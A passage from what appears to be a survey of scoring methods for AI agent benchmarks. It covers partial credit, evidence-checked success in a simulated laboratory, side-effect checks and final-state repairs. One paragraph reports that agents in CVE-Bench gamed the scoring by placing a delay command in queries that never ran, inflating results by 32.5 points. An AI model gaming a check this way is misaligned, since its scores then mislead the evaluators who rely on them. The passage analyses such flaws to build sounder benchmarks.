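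Partial credit can also be measured at the final state. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which evaluates agents in conversations with users, measures progress at the final turn. It then takes the maximum over several complete conversations rather than over timesteps. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its conversations would succeed at least once in eight tries 83% of the time. That number is useful if the user can try eight times and recognise the best result. Averaging the final progress over the eight conversations would give partial credit without rewarding luck.

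### Checking the evidence and the side effects

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a strict rule for success with a separate record of progress. The benchmark is a simulated laboratory in which an agent uses a robot arm to carry out 35 experiments, such as finding the concentration of an acid. The hidden values change between instances, so the agent can't recall the answer.

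The agent submits one result and lists the instrument readings that support it. The environment then seals its own record of the episode, and a program calculates

success = *G* × [*e* ≤ 1]

The bracket is 1 if the error *e* is within the tolerance and 0 otherwise. If the task has several quantities, *e* is the largest error relative to its tolerance, so a good value can't make up for a bad one. *G* is 1 only if the submission passes every other check. These checks require that the instruments produced the cited readings during this episode and under the required conditions, and that the reported set-up matches the real one.

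In the 30 experiments that ask for a specific quantity or set-up, the agent must also put back every part it no longer needs. In the other five, which ask for the best design, the program gives separate credit for this. An agent fails if it guesses the concentration correctly, because it has no readings to cite, or if it measures the concentration properly but leaves the bench untidy.

This addresses two weaknesses of a simple final-state check. The evidence shows that the agent did the work, which the idle agent in τ-bench never had to prove. The check on the bench covers lasting side effects unrelated to the answer.

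Six milestones, from first acting on the apparatus to restoring the bench, show where failed runs stop, but they don't count toward the success rate. The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 41.4% of the tasks, and four agents succeeded in fewer than 9%. For the strongest agents, 49% to 56% of failed runs ended after the agent had enough readings. These runs failed because the result was outside the tolerance or the experiment was incomplete. The success rate alone would not separate them from runs in which the robot never took a reading.

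Scoring from a record can also go wrong. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. The scoring program confirmed one kind of attack by checking the database log for a delay command. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it, which inflated the results by 32.5 percentage points. A check on a record needs to confirm that the action had its effect.

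### Repairs that keep the final state as the main measure

Repairs to final-state scoring differ in whether they can give credit to an episode that ends in the wrong state. If a repair can't, the final state remains the main measure.

| Repair | Can an episode that ends in the wrong state earn credit? |
|---|---|
| A countdown, a stop action or more time | No |
| Proof that the agent handled a request it had to refuse | No |
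| Safety conditions checked during the episode | No |
| A correct closing report | No |
| Verified evidence and a restored bench | No |
| Partial credit for the last timestep | Yes, for what is still right at the end |
| Highest progress reached | Yes, including progress the agent has undone |
| Average over completed stages | Yes, including stages the agent has undone |

The first repair changes when an episode ends. The next four can only lower a score, so an agent can't benefit from a lucky moment. IGLU's F1 score gives partial credit for the last timestep, so it still depends only on the final state. The last two rules can help explain failures without changing final-state scoring, but they replace it if they decide the ranking.

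Some tasks require steps that the final state can't confirm. In the RoboCasa-Mem task CanRecall, the robot has to close two cabinets, remember what is in them, reopen the right one and take out the items. The final state doesn't show whether the robot ever closed the doors, and a robot that left them open would not have needed its memory. Chen, Ye and colleagues therefore count the task as a success only if the robot completes the earlier stages and reaches the correct final state.
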